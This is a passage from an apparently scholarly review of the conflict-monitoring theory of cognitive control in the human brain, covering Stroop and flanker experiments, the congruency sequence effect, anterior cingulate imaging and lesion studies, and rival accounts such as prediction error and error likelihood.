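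The modellers also chose to measure conflict at the output units of each network, and they did not establish how much conflict is enough to matter. A rise in energy does not indicate what to do about it. In the simulations, the task instructions already determined whether control should strengthen attention to the ink or to the central letter, and conflict could affect only by how much. Blais and colleagues showed that this can be too crude. People adjust separately to particular colours that usually appear with conflicting words, but a Stroop network that changed its attention to all colours together could not reproduce this. The network did reproduce it when conflict on a trial changed attention only to the colour that had just appeared.

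A signal can be useful even if it does not identify the right action. Botvinick and colleagues describe a neural network that Dean Pomerleau used in 1992 to steer a vehicle by camera. On an ordinary road, the activity of its output units formed a single smooth peak around one steering direction. At a fork, both roads activated the steering units, so the output no longer matched any single peak. The system measured this mismatch and used it to request outside guidance.

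But the vehicle had no habit of taking either road. A driver who has gone home the same way hundreds of times may reach the fork with only one response active. Similarly, people who had rehearsed their verbs no longer showed detectable ACC activity when they produced them.

Botvinick's group regarded conflict as a potential early warning, since pain and criticism come only after something has gone wrong. It can give that warning only if the right response is already active enough to compete. In the earlier example, "drive home" had an activation of 0.8 and "turn for the fish store" had 0.5. Multiplying them gives a conflict of 0.40, so the monitor would detect some conflict even though the habit is much more active. If the driver has the fish store firmly in mind and the activation for turning rises to 0.9, conflict rises to 0.72. If he has nearly forgotten the fish store and that activation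 falls to 0.05, conflict is only 0.04, and the monitor would give almost no warning.

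## Does conflict on one trial increase control on the next?

Measuring conflict helps people override a habit only if the measurement changes what they do. In a second set of simulations, Botvinick and colleagues connected the conflict monitor to the units that exert control, so that conflict on one trial changed the strength of control on the next. This loop reproduced three ways people adjust to a task. Critics soon argued that memory could produce the best known of the three without any change in control, and psychologists have been testing that claim ever since.

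### Turning conflict into control

After each trial, the simulation updates control with this rule:

*C*(*t*+1) = λ*C*(*t*) + (1 − λ)(α*E*(*t*) + β)

*C*(*t*) is the strength of control on trial *t*. *E*(*t*) is the conflict on that trial, measured as energy, which the flanker simulation adds up over the whole trial. The constant α sets how strongly conflict affects control, and the constant β is the level control would settle at if there were no conflict. λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old level of control that carries over to the next trial. Control would depend only on the trial just finished if λ were 0, and would change very slowly if λ were close to 1.

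In the flanker simulation, *C* is the input to the attention unit for the central letter. The three attention units receive a total input of 3, so each of the two side units receives (3 − *C*)/2. At *C* = 1 the network attends equally to all three positions, and at *C* = 3 it attends only to the centre.

Botvinick's group set λ to 0.5, α to 4.41 and β to 1.08. Suppose that control starts at 1.5, so that each side gets 0.75, and that the display HHSHH then produces a conflict of 0.3 (an invented figure). The new level of control is

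0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × (4.41 × 0.3 + 1.08) ≈ 1.95

and attention to each side falls to 0.52. If the display had been HHHHH, with a conflict of only 0.05, control would have fallen to 1.40 and attention to each side would have risen to 0.80. A conflict of about 0.095 would have left control where it was.

The table follows the first case through three more trials, all congruent and all with a conflict of 0.05.

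| Display just shown | Conflict | Control on the next trial | Attention to each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHSHH | 0.30 | 1.95 | 0.52 |
| HHHHH | 0.05 | 1.63 | 0.69 |
| SSSSS | 0.05 | 1.46 | 0.77 |
| HHHHH | 0.05 | 1.38 | 0.81 |

The extra control from the incongruent trial halves with each later trial. If those later trials were also incongruent, control would rise further, but only up to a limit, because the flankers cause less conflict when the network attends to them less.

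If a rule like this governs the driver on his way to the fish store, his control will be close to its lowest level at the junction, where he needs it, because a long, easy stretch of road produces little conflict. Missing the turning might make him more careful afterwards, but too late to prevent that mistake.

### Three adjustments from one loop

The first simulation concerned the congruency sequence effect, which Gratton, Coles and Donchin reported in 1992. In their flanker experiment, irrelevant letters interfered less after an incongruent trial than after a congruent one. People responded faster to an incongruent display, and slower to a congruent one, when the previous display had been incongruent. The network showed the same pattern when it received congruent and incongruent displays equally often and in random order. Conflict on an incongruent trial narrowed its attention to the centre,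 so the flankers did less to slow or speed up its response on the next trial.

The second simulation used the Stroop network, with conflict strengthening the colour-naming unit. Tzelgov, Henik and Berger had varied how often conflicting words appeared, from 12.5% of trials to 37.5%. People were slowed less by conflicting words when those words were common, while the benefit of a matching word hardly changed. The network reproduced both results. Its λ was 0.95, so each trial contributed only 5% to the new level of control. The effect of frequent conflict therefore built up over many trials.

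The third simulation used a task without distractors. In Laming's experiments, participants judged which of two standard lines a new line matched. After an error they became slower and more accurate, then returned to normal over the next few trials. Botvinick and colleagues modelled this with a unit that brings both responses closer to their thresholds before the stimulus appears, which makes responses faster but more prone to error. They gave α a negative value, so that conflict made this unit less active. Errors produce a great deal of conflict, so the network responded more slowly and accurately after them. It slowed most after the errors with the most conflict, much as people in a 1993 experiment slowed most after errors with a large ERN.

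These results show that one kind of loop can produce all three patterns, but not that the brain uses it. The modellers also fitted a separate λ to each task (0.5, 0.95 and 0.75). Because conflict drives the adjustment, the loop predicts, unlike a theory based on errors, that people should also become slower and more accurate after a correct response that was difficult, for example because the stimulus was hard to see.

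### ACC activity from trial to trial

The congruency sequence effect is another test of whether the ACC measures conflict or exerts control. If the ACC measures conflict, it should respond more strongly to an incongruent display after a congruent trial, when attention is less focused, than after an incongruent one. If it exerts control, it should respond more strongly after an incongruent trial.

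An fMRI experiment published in 1999, which Botvinick and colleagues describe, compared these predictions while people did the flanker task. The participants showed the congruency sequence effect, and on incongruent trials the ACC was more active if the previous trial had been congruent. This is what the conflict theory predicts. (One sentence in the 2001 article reverses the two kinds of trial by mistake.)

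The 1999 experiment did not establish that ACC activity leads to more control. Kerns and colleagues (2004), in *Anterior Cingulate Conflict Monitoring and Adjustments in Control*, looked for that link in 23 people doing the Stroop task, with a new word every three seconds. They analysed only trials on which neither the word nor the ink colour repeated. Participants were 56 milliseconds faster on incongruent trials that followed another incongruent trial than on those that followed a congruent one. On congruent trials, the type of the previous trial made a difference of only 1.4 milliseconds, which was not reliable. The theory predicts that people will be somewhat slower on congruent trials that follow an incongruent one. Kerns and colleagues point out, however, that matching words often give little help in the Stroop task, so paying less attention to them may not have slowed people much.

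They then split the incongruent trials that followed another incongruent trial into a faster and a slower half. The ACC had been more active just before the faster responses. Similarly, people slowed down more after an error if the ACC had been more active during it. An area of the right lateral prefrontal cortex was more active on the trials with the largest adjustments, and also when the ACC had been more active on the trial before. This relation between the ACC and the prefrontal area remained after the investigators controlled for activity in a region of the temporal lobe, so it did not simply reflect a general rise and fall in brain activity.

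The order of events fits a monitor that passes its measurement to a controller. But the evidence is correlational, and Kerns and colleagues acknowledge that a third area might influence both regions. They also had no data on how the ACC would strengthen control. It might act on the prefrontal cortex directly or through the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem nucleus that affects alertness across much of the brain.

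### Three ways to get the effect without conflict

The congruency sequence effect is evidence for the loop only if conflict causes it. In 2003, Mayr, Awh and Laurey pointed out a problem with flanker tasks that use only two letters. When one congruent display follows another, either every letter repeats (HHHHH then HHHHH) or every letter changes (HHHHH then SSSSS). The same is true of two incongruent displays in a row. When an incongruent display follows a congruent one, or the reverse, some letters repeat and others change.

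Partial repetition slows people down. Someone who has just seen HHHHH and pressed the key for H has briefly linked the H flankers with that key. If HHSHH comes next, the flankers bring back the response for H, which is now wrong. When HHHHH follows HHSHH, the flankers bring back the response for S, which is also wrong. Memory therefore slows people on the same two sequences that the conflict theory predicts will be slow.

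Using more colours or letters reduces repetition but can create another problem, because some pairings may become more common than others. Suppose a Stroop experiment has four colours and half the trials are congruent. The word RED then appears in red ink 50% of the time and in each other colour about 17% of the time, so people can learn to predict the ink from the word. Schmidt and Weissman (2014), in *Congruency Sequence Effects without Feature Integration or Contingency Learning Confounds*, explain that people benefit more from such a prediction just after a trial with a common pairing. Because the common pairings are the congruent ones, the larger benefit looks like an effect of conflict. This may have contributed to the 2004 Stroop result, since Kerns and colleagues removed repetitions but made only 30% of their trials incongruent.

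The third explanation, which Gratton's group originally gave, is that people may expect the next trial to be like the last one and prepare for it.

*Is conflict adaptation an illusion?* (Schmidt, Notebaert and Van Den Bussche, 2015) extends the objection to the whole field. To study adjustments in control, experimenters have to vary how often stimuli appear and in what order, and participants can learn these patterns whether or not they experience conflict.

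### Experiments that remove repetition and learned pairings

Schmidt and Weissman tested 16 adults with a method that removes the first two problems. On each trial, five distracting arrows appeared for 133 milliseconds, followed almost at once by a single larger arrow, the target, and participants indicated which way the target pointed. All the arrows pointed left or right on odd-numbered trials and up or down on even-numbered trials, so no direction could repeat from one trial to the next. Each set of distractors came before a matching target as often as before an opposite one, so the distractors did not predict the correct response.

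The congruency sequence effect was still present. Misleading arrows slowed people by 84 milliseconds after a congruent trial and by 64 after an incongruent one. Most of this difference came from congruent trials, where responses were about 14 milliseconds slower after an incongruent trial, while responses on incongruent trials were only 6 milliseconds faster. Kerns and colleagues had found almost all the adjustment on incongruent trials. The conflict theory allows for both patterns, since the balance depends on how much the distractors help and how much they harm, but it does not predict the proportions in a new task without further assumptions.

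The same method has not always produced the effect. Schmidt and Weissman list failures in a flanker task with arrows and in tasks where people had to ignore where a stimulus appeared. In a flanker task with colours, Kim and Cho found the effect when participants made all four responses with one hand, but not when they used two fingers of each hand. A general-purpose conflict monitor should not be so sensitive to which fingers people use. The arrow task that works well presents the distractors first, which may help by giving them time to evoke a response before the target appears.

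### What people expect and what they do

*Even with time, conflict adaptation is not made of expectancies* (Jiménez and Méndez, 2014) tested whether expectation explains the effect. Eighteen students did a Stroop task in which red and green alternated with blue and yellow, which again removed repetitions and uneven pairings. Conflicting words slowed them by 52 milliseconds after a congruent trial and 36 after an incongruent one. In separate blocks, the students indicated what they expected by betting one, two or three points on whether the next trial would be congruent.

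The table gives their average bets alongside the interference in the ordinary blocks. Positive numbers are bets on a congruent trial, and negative numbers are bets on an incongruent one.

| Trials just before | Average bet | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| Three congruent | −0.85 | 62 ms |
| One congruent | 0.50 | 41 ms |
| One incongruent | −0.44 | 49 ms |
| Three incongruent | 0.76 | 12 ms |

After three congruent trials, the students thought an incongruent one was due, yet interference from the word was near its highest. If they had prepared for an incongruent trial, interference should have been lower than usual. After three incongruent trials, they expected a congruent one, yet interference was at its lowest.

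Expectations did matter in the blocks with bets. When students had just bet that the next trial would be congruent, the gap in response time between congruent and incongruent trials was 135 milliseconds, compared with 39 when they had bet on an incongruent one. So people can use an expectation to adjust their attention, but apparently they don't do so in an ordinary Stroop task unless asked to predict.

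Another result in the table fits the conflict theory poorly. Interference was no lower after a single incongruent trial (49 milliseconds) than after a single congruent one (41 milliseconds), and the adjustment appeared only after several trials of the same kind. In an earlier experiment by Jiménez and Méndez, each word appeared immediately after the previous response, and the adjustment again appeared only over several trials. The control rule can produce this pattern if λ is close to 1, because any one trial then has little effect. Jiménez and Méndez prefer to interpret the adjustment as a kind of inertia, in which people get better at whatever the last few trials required, rather than as a strategic response to the most recent conflict.

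In *Cognitive control adjustments are dependent on the level of conflict*, Bognar, Szekely and colleagues (2024) tested the expectation account with a much larger experiment that varied the amount of conflict. They recruited 347 students in Hungary, Italy and Singapore and published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. The students did a flanker task with displays such as FFFFF (no conflict), FPPPF (low conflict) and FFPFF (high conflict). If people expect the same level of conflict to repeat, they should do best on a low-conflict display after another low-conflict display, as an earlier study with 31 participants had found. If control depends on conflict instead, they should do even better on a low-conflict display after a high-conflict one.

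The larger study favoured conflict as the explanation, because the difference between low-conflict and no-conflict displays was smaller after a high-conflict trial than after a low-conflict one. A high-conflict trial gave people no extra advantage on another high-conflict trial, though the theory might suggest it should. Bognar and colleagues point out that harder displays may be more unpleasant, so their results cannot separate conflict from the negative feelings it causes.

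### What remains of the effect

The broadest evidence comes from *Meta-analytic evidence for the complex mechanisms underlying congruency sequence effect* (Lee, Verhaeghen and colleagues, 2025), which combined 311 experiments from 146 studies. It measured the effect with Hedges' *g*, which compares the size of an effect with how much it varies between people, and by convention 0.8 or more is large. The average was 1.28 in experiments that allowed repetitions and 0.95 in those designed to remove both repetitions and learned pairings. In the experiments that reported response times, the effect averaged a modest 29 milliseconds, compared with 54 for the basic difference between congruent and incongruent trials.

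The drop from 1.28 to 0.95 suggests that memory inflates the effect but does not account for most of it. The drop is only a rough estimate of memory's share, because the two groups of experiments also used different tasks. Lee and colleagues found signs that small studies with negative results may have gone unpublished, although a standard correction for this did not change the average.

They also found that tasks with a larger basic interference effect did not produce a larger sequence effect. This is harder to fit to the control rule, because more interference should mean more conflict and therefore more adjustment. However, this comparison across experiments is a weak test, since the tasks differed in many other ways. Bognar and colleagues found that more conflict did lead to more adjustment within a single task.

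Removing the effects of memory also does not establish that conflict changes attention. In *The role of temporal predictability for early attentional adjustments after conflict*, Bombeke, Langford and colleagues (2017) looked for a change in attention more directly by presenting the relevant and irrelevant information at different times in Stroop and flanker tasks. They found evidence of such a change in only one of four experiments.

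Egner (2014), in *Creatures of habit (and control)*, argues that the control and memory explanations are compatible. He proposes that people learn at several levels at once, from particular stimuli and responses to more abstract features of the task. They might therefore remember that they were concentrating on the ink just as they remember that the word was RED, and a second incongruent trial could bring back that state of attention. This would explain why the effect is real but hard to separate from memory effects. Conflict would then be one of several things that a person associates with a way of attending, rather than the quantity that sets the level of control.

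### Awareness and transfer to other tasks

The control rule doesn't include whether the person notices the conflict. Desender, Van Opstal and Van den Bussche argued in 2014 that this matters, because their results suggested that consciously experiencing conflict is crucial to whether people adapt. A commentary on their study, *Experience a conflict—either consciously or not*, offers another explanation for the same data. Conflict in the brain may cause both the experience and the adjustment, in which case they will tend to occur together even if neither depends on the other.

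The commentary also explains why comparing congruent and incongruent trials cannot easily decide between these views. Conflict can arise from sources the experimenter did not intend. The word BLUE, for instance, shares the letters L and E with YELLOW and may partly activate that response. A person who reports feeling conflict may therefore have had more of it than the display suggests. Recording small muscle contractions for the wrong response might measure the conflict more directly. If the adjustment does not depend on awareness, a person could become more careful without having noticed any conflict.

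The adjustment seems to depend on staying with the same task. In experiments that mixed two tasks, Lee and colleagues found an average effect of 1.54 when the task repeated and only 0.27 when it changed. In another meta-analysis, Zhu and colleagues found less transfer the more the two tasks differed. So conflict mostly strengthens control over what the person is already doing. A driver who has just had to concentrate at a confusing roundabout may steer more carefully through the next one, but is probably not much more likely to remember the fish.

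## Does overriding a habit depend on the anterior cingulate cortex?

The control rule does not depend on where in the brain the conflict monitor is. Botvinick and colleagues placed it in the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), which commits the theory to three claims. The first is that the ACC is active when people experience conflict. The second is that its activity reflects the conflict itself rather than something that tends to accompany it. The third is that people whose ACC does not work will be worse at overriding a prepotent response, at adjusting after conflict, or at both. Imaging and electrical recordings provide evidence about the first two claims. Testing the third requires studying people whose ACC is disrupted, usually by brain damage.

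### What imaging supports

The first claim is well supported. Besides the 1998 and 1999 experiments by Botvinick's group, many imaging studies have used the multi-source interference task, in which people see three digits and press a button for the one that differs from the other two. The left, middle and right buttons stand for 1, 2 and 3. The answer to 100 is 1, which is on the left, like its button. The answer to 331 is also 1, but the 1's position and the two 3s both suggest the right button. Studies with this task have found activity in the dorsal ACC, according to *Neural correlates of interference resolution in the multi-source interference task* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2018).

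The second claim is harder to establish. Roelofs (2020), in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, describes an experiment in which the ACC was more active on neutral trials than on congruent ones, although neither should produce conflict between responses. In another, the ACC became active when a cue signaled that the next trial would be congruent, before there was anything to respond to. Roelofs concludes that the ACC exerts control and does not monitor conflict. However, some earlier studies found more activity for congruent words than for neutral ones, so the comparison may depend heavily on the details of the task.

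Kerns and colleagues found that ACC activity on one trial predicted prefrontal activity on the next. Hendrick, Ide and colleagues (2010), in *Dissociable Processes of Cognitive Control during Error and Non-Error Conflicts*, looked for a similar link in 60 adults doing a stop-signal task. People whose ACC region was more active when they managed to stop also showed a larger rise in prefrontal activity when one stop trial followed another. But activity in visual areas, parietal areas and the insula, a region folded inside the side of the brain, predicted that rise about equally well, and the ACC did not account for the link between those areas and the rise. A weakness of the study is that Hendrick and colleagues had to assume that people exerted more control after a stop trial, because a successful stop has no response time.

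### Recordings from inside the brain

An fMRI signal combines the activity of many nerve cells, so researchers have also looked for single cells that respond to conflict. For years they found none in the ACC of monkeys. Boschin, Brkic and colleagues (2016), in *Distinct Roles for the Anterior Cingulate and Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortices*, review two explanations. One is that most of the monkeys responded with their eyes, and such experiments found conflict-sensitive cells in another area, the supplementary eye fields. The other is that the tasks may have lacked a distractor that monkeys find hard to ignore.

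Later experiments fit both explanations. When Ebitz and Platt had monkeys look at a target while ignoring pictures of other monkeys' faces, cells in the ACC responded to the conflict. The cells responded less consistently when the distractors were scrambled versions of the pictures. In a task that used arm movements and a heavily practised response, another group found conflict-sensitive cells in a motor part of the monkey cingulate cortex.

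The best evidence from people comes from recordings made during brain surgery. In *Human Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex Neurons Mediate Ongoing Behavioral Adaptation* (2012), Sheth, Mian and colleagues recorded 59 cells in six patients who were about to have a small part of the dorsal ACC destroyed to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. The patients did the three-digit task during the recordings. Twenty-four of the cells responded mainly after the digits appeared, and these fired faster when there was more interference.

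Sheth and colleagues also tested whether the cells' firing rate depended only on the number of possible responses. The displays 323 and 331 each evoke two responses, one correct and one wrong. In 323, only the 3s evoke the wrong response, because the 2 is in the position that matches its button. In 331, the 3s and the position of the 1 both evoke the same wrong response. The cells fired faster for displays like 331, which have two sources of conflict instead of one.

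Contrary to the theory, the cells fired more on difficult trials if the previous trial had also involved interference. Imaging studies had found less ACC activity in that situation, as the theory predicts. Sheth and colleagues suggest that fMRI mainly reflects the input to an area over several seconds, while they recorded its output within the first second. That could reconcile the measurements. But because the cells combine present and past difficulty, they look more like a running estimate of how demanding the task is than like the conflict signal in the 2001 control rule. In that rule, conflict belongs to a single trial, and the level of control carries over to the next.

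Conflict signals also appear outside the ACC. *Cascade of neural processing orchestrates cognitive control in human frontal cortex* reports that electrodes inside patients' brains picked up such signals in the ACC, the lateral prefrontal cortex and two other frontal areas during a Stroop task. In *Conflict detection and resolution in macaque frontal eye fields*, Yao and Vanduffel (2024) recorded from two monkeys and found cells in an area that helps direct the eyes that registered conflict about 100 milliseconds after the cue that caused it. If several areas carry the signal, a person who lost the ACC might still have a usable measure of conflict.

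### People with a damaged ACC

Damage confined to the ACC is rare, so most studies have tested only a handful of patients. In 2005, Fellows and Farah gave the Stroop task to four people with damage to the dorsal ACC. The patients were slower overall than healthy people, but conflicting words did not slow them any more than they slowed healthy people. The patients also adjusted normally when the proportion of conflicting words changed.

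Boschin and colleagues point out that these patients did the block of mostly conflicting words first. By the time conflict became rare, naming the ink may have become fairly automatic, leaving little need for a monitor. This might explain why the patients adjusted normally, but not how they coped with the first block.

Other studies found a more specific problem. Di Pellegrino, Ciaramelli and Ladavas (2007), in *The Regulation of Cognitive Control following Rostral Anterior Cingulate Cortex Lesion*, used a Simon task, in which people respond to one feature of a stimulus, such as its colour, and ignore which side it appears on. Healthy people, and patients with damage outside the frontal lobes, showed less interference after an incongruent trial. Eight patients with damage to the front part of the ACC showed the same interference regardless of the previous trial, and did not slow down normally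 after errors.

Maier and di Pellegrino (2012), in *Impaired conflict adaptation in an emotional task context*, then asked patients with similar damage to classify faces with words written across them. The patients failed to adjust to conflict when judging the expression on the face, but adjusted normally when judging whether the face was male or female. If the damaged area monitored conflict of every kind, they should have failed at both tasks.

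Sheth and colleagues retested four of their patients immediately after the operation, so they could compare the same people before and after damage. The patients made errors on 1.3% of trials, compared with 1.4% before, and their average speed had not changed. Difficult displays still slowed them, but it no longer mattered whether the previous display had been easy or difficult. The patients could therefore still override a habit, but they no longer adjusted to the difficulty of the previous display. This is the strongest lesion evidence for the theory, though the patients had just had brain surgery and had already practised the task, and the study had no comparison group with surgery elsewhere.

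Boschin and colleagues found that three patients with ACC damage were not significantly worse than healthy people at handling conflict or adjusting to it. The task was card sorting, in which the colour match and the shape match could be different cards. Three patients with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex handled the conflict normally but did not adjust to it. Monkeys with similar lesions had shown the same pattern on the same task. With three patients in a group, however, only a very large impairment could have reached significance, and the damaged parts of the ACC did not overlap from one patient to the next.

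Boschin and colleagues propose that the ACC matters when an instruction conflicts with an existing habit, but not when two newly learned rules conflict. If so, it would matter more for overriding habits than for conflict in general. The results from the monkeys that had to ignore faces fit this idea, but those from Fellows and Farah's patients do not, because reading is clearly a habit.

ACC damage may also make people slower to notice their errors. Modirrousta and Fellows (2008), in *Dorsal Medial Prefrontal Cortex Plays a Necessary Role in Rapid Error Prediction*, gave flanker tasks to five patients whose damage included the dorsal ACC. The patients slowed down after errors as healthy people do, and corrected about as many of them (66%, compared with 68%). But their corrections took 709 milliseconds on average, compared with 223 for healthy people. In a separate memory task, healthy people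 were unsure of 70% of their wrong responses as they made them, while the patients were unsure of only 14%, although few participants made enough errors to compare.

| Study | Patients with ACC damage | Override on the current trial | Adjustment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows and Farah | 4 | Normal, but slow overall | Normal |
| Di Pellegrino and colleagues | 8 | No worse than other patients | Lost |
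| Modirrousta and Fellows | 5 | Varied between patients | Normal slowing after errors |
| Sheth and colleagues | 4 | Normal | Lost |
| Boschin and colleagues | 3 | No significant impairment | No significant impairment |

Larger studies have also disagreed. Gläscher and colleagues (2012) compared the location of brain damage in 344 patients with their performance on a range of tests, and linked cognitive control to a network that included the lateral prefrontal cortex and the ACC. Alexander, Stuss and colleagues (2007), in *Regional frontal injuries cause distinct impairments in cognitive control*, found that damage to the upper inner part of the right frontal lobe made people slower and less accurate on a Stroop task. That region includes the ACC, but also several areas involved in movement, and damage to any of these might have caused the impairment. Mansouri, Egner and Buckley, in *Monitoring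 Demands for Executive Control*, reviewed the work on humans and other primates and concluded that ACC damage does not reliably abolish adjustments to conflict in either group.

### A test with 176 patients

Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues (2024) made the most ambitious attempt to settle the third claim in *Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex*. They studied 176 patients at a London hospital, most of whom had a tumour or had suffered a stroke, and 81 healthy people of similar age and education. The damage was mainly in the frontal lobes in 102 patients and further back in 74.

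Each person received a sheet of 112 colour words, each printed in a different colour from the one it named, and had two minutes to name as many of the ink colours as they could. The score was the number of correct answers. If someone finished early, the investigators calculated how many they would have named in the full two minutes. In a separate word-fluency test, participants produced as many words beginning with S as they could.

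| Group | Inks named correctly | Words beginning with S |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 108.7 | 18.4 |
| Damage towards the back of the brain | 102.8 | 16.6 |
| Right frontal damage | 94.2 | 13.7 |
| Left frontal damage | 77.4 | 11.1 |

The left frontal group did significantly worse on the Stroop test than every other group in the table. Finding out which areas mattered was difficult, as in all such studies, because a stroke tends to damage everything that one artery supplies. An area may seem important only because the same strokes also damage another area that is. Cipolotti and colleagues therefore built a statistical model that separates two patterns: which areas tend to be damaged together, and which damage goes with low scores.

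In this model, Stroop scores depended on areas on the outer side of the left frontal lobe and neighbouring temporal areas, not on the ACC. The investigators had defined the ACC region by where published imaging studies of the Stroop task had found activity, and they used a lenient statistical threshold to avoid missing a weak effect. When they predicted scores directly, adding information about ACC damage made the model worse by a standard measure that penalises unnecessary complexity.

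A negative result like this is weak evidence if too few patients had the relevant damage. In the same group of patients, however, performance on the fluency test did depend on areas on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, including part of the ACC region. The study could therefore detect an effect of ACC damage, at least one as large as the effect on fluency.

Every patient had damage on only one side of the brain, and the frontal patients took the tests an average of about eleven months after it occurred, so the undamaged half of the ACC may have compensated for the damage. Sheth and colleagues' patients, by contrast, had surgical damage to both halves and no time to recover before the retest.

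### Override and adjustment in a single score

The sheet contained no congruent words, so Cipolotti and colleagues could not measure how much the conflict slowed people or whether people adjusted from one trial to the next. They argue that they did not need these measures, because damage to the ACC should lower the total score whether the ACC helps to override the word or only adjusts control. They found that damage to the ACC did not lower the score.

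This is a fairly convincing test of override. Conflicting words slowed Stroop's students greatly even on sheets that contained nothing else, which is evidence against Boschin and colleagues' worry that people who see only conflicting words might start naming ink colors automatically. The patients must therefore have been overriding the habit of reading for most of the two minutes.

It also counts against the 2001 model as published. In the model's flanker simulation, a broken monitor that always registered zero would let control fall to its minimum of 1.08. Each side position would then receive an input of 0.96, almost as much as the centre, and the flankers would interfere badly on every trial. If the brain worked this way, people with a damaged ACC should find the Stroop test very hard.

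But control might not depend so heavily on the monitor. If the instructions are enough to keep a person's attention on the ink, losing the monitor would remove only the fine adjustment, as it seems to have done in the surgical patients. That would barely change the total score. Healthy people in the London study took about 1.10 seconds per word. Someone who lost the whole 56-millisecond advantage that Kerns and colleagues found after an incongruent trial would take 1.16 seconds and name about 103 inks instead of 109. Scores among healthy people had a standard deviation of 20, so a loss of five or six would be easy to miss.

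Given the lesion evidence, people probably do not need the ACC to override a habit in the Stroop task. It is still unclear whether they need it to adjust after conflict, because the largest study did not measure adjustment and the small ones had inconsistent results.

### Is a conflict monitor a coherent idea?

Cipolotti and colleagues think that more experiments may be beside the point, because they find the theory itself confused. They make three objections.

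They argue first that complex behaviour does not require a separate controller. Large language models can hold long and varied conversations, yet nobody designed them with a controller or a way to detect when one is needed. Botvinick and Plaut's coffee-making network supports the same point on a smaller scale, since it chose between routines without a separate control signal. But Botvinick's group proposed a monitor to explain particular findings, such as the slowing after errors and the smaller interference after incongruent trials, not because they thought complex behaviour would be impossible without one. The brain may still use a controller even if other systems can manage without it. A rival theory still has to explain those findings, as memory accounts of the congruency sequence effect attempt to do.

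The second objection concerns the word "detection". Cipolotti and colleagues argue that anything that can detect something must also be able to miss it, as a person can miss a flash of light. Nerve cells are only connected to one another, so they have nothing to notice or miss. Cipolotti and colleagues also argue that behaviour varies continuously between simple and complex, which leaves no natural threshold at which a detector should respond.

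The 2001 model of conflict monitoring holds up fairly well against the objection that detecting conflict requires an inner observer. Its monitor registers conflict only in the sense that a thermostat registers temperature. Noise or damage could still cause it to give no signal while two responses compete. It doesn't need a threshold, because conflict varies by degree and control adjusts by degree in response. "Measure" would describe what the monitor does just as well as "detect".

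The third objection is the most serious. Cipolotti and colleagues argue that whether two actions conflict depends on what the person is trying to achieve. For someone typing "kilo", ending the word with L is no smaller a mistake than ending it with T, even though L is next to O on the keyboard. A useful conflict signal would have to take account of the person's goals and of every action that might serve them. But the controller is the system that works this out, so it would have to produce the signal that is meant to guide it.

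The 2001 model avoids this circularity at the moment of action because its monitor computes conflict from existing inhibitory links and needs no information about goals. If the units for O and L are both active and inhibit each other, there is conflict, whichever letter is right. Control does affect later conflict, but only from one trial to the next, which makes it a feedback loop rather than a circular definition. The typing example does show that the model leaves out how much a mistake would matter, since energy measures only how strongly two responses compete.

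Cipolotti and colleagues anticipate the appeal to inhibitory links, and reply that mutual inhibition is the wrong kind of conflict to guide a controller. They also argue that only the consequences of a choice show whether it was right, so no part of the brain can learn to correct another without that feedback. Their argument still allows for a monitor shaped by past consequences. A person often penalised for pressing two keys at once could acquire an inhibitory link between the responses, and a monitor could then detect conflict from that link before the next mistake. They accept that a system trained on its results may organise itself in any way that works, but they would credit the control to the whole system rather than to one part.

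The objection still applies to actions that conflict only because of a particular goal, such as drinking a coffee on the way to a blood test that requires fasting. Until the person connects the coffee with the test, there may be no inhibitory link for a monitor to read, and once they make that connection, they have already noticed the problem.

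## What other quantities could tell a person to override a habit?

Someone who absent-mindedly drinks coffee before a fasting blood test may experience no conflict and discover the mistake when the nurse sends them home. They may be more careful before the next test. Conflict is therefore not the only possible sign that a habit needs overriding. Researchers have proposed several other signs to explain the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) activity that Botvinick and colleagues attributed to conflict.

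| Possible signal | What the brain would measure | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | How strongly incompatible responses are active together | During the choice, or just after an error |
| Negative prediction error | How much worse things are than expected | At the first sign that things are worse |
| Error likelihood | How often this cue has led to errors before | As soon as the cue appears |
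| Surprise | How far events differ from what was predicted, for better or worse | When an event happens, or fails to happen on time |
| Time on task | How long the person has been working on a response | Continuously until the response |

A hard trial tends to raise all five signals. It evokes competing responses, takes longer and more often ends in a mistake. To tell the signals apart, experimenters have to find situations in which one rises without the others.

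### Outcomes worse than expected

In 2002 Clay Holroyd and Michael Coles proposed that the ACC responds to prediction errors, the differences between what people get and what they expected. In their theory, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, register whether events are better or worse than expected. When events are worse, a signal reaches the ACC, which uses it to improve performance (Zendehrouh, Gharibzadeh and Towhidkhah, *The hypothetical cost-conflict monitor*, 2014).

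Suppose a gambler expects to win £5 on average and wins nothing. The prediction error is 0 − 5 = −5. If the gambler had expected to lose £5, the same result would give 0 − (−5) = +5. Scalp recordings show this dependence on expectations. A negative wave called the feedback-related negativity appears 230 to 330 milliseconds after people learn of a bad outcome. Shenhav and colleagues describe gambling experiments in which the possible outcomes were a loss or zero, and the wave followed the loss but not zero. When the possible outcomes ranged from zero to a win, the wave followed zero.

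Botvinick and colleagues had found it hard to attribute such waves to conflict, since the gambler has nothing left to choose. Zendehrouh and colleagues tried to defend the conflict account by proposing a second monitor, which measures conflict between the expected costs of the possible outcomes while the person waits for the result. They call the proposal speculative.

Holroyd and Coles could also explain why the brain sometimes reacts to an error before any feedback. In one of their experiments, people learned by trial and error which button to press for each picture. For some pictures, one button was always right, and as people learned this, the negative wave began to follow the wrong press instead of the feedback. For others, the feedback was random, and the wave continued to follow it. A prediction error should behave this way, because it arises as soon as a person could know that things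 are going badly. This idea comes from temporal-difference learning, a model that updates its predictions from moment to moment. According to Alexander and Brown, the model became a foundation of neuroscience in the 1990s, when researchers related its error term to the activity of dopamine cells.

This theory has more difficulty explaining why the ACC is active when people answer an incongruent trial correctly, since nothing has gone wrong on such a trial unless the stimulus itself counts as bad news.

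### The learned likelihood of error

A person who knew that a situation often leads to mistakes could take care before making one. Joshua Brown and Todd Braver, who had also co-authored the 2001 conflict theory, suggested in 2005 that the ACC learns how likely a mistake is in a given situation. Participants in their experiment pressed a key to show which way an arrow pointed. On some trials, a second arrow then appeared, which meant they had to press the other key instead. With one colour of cue, the second arrow tended to come so late that people failed to switch about half the time, while with another colour they rarely failed.

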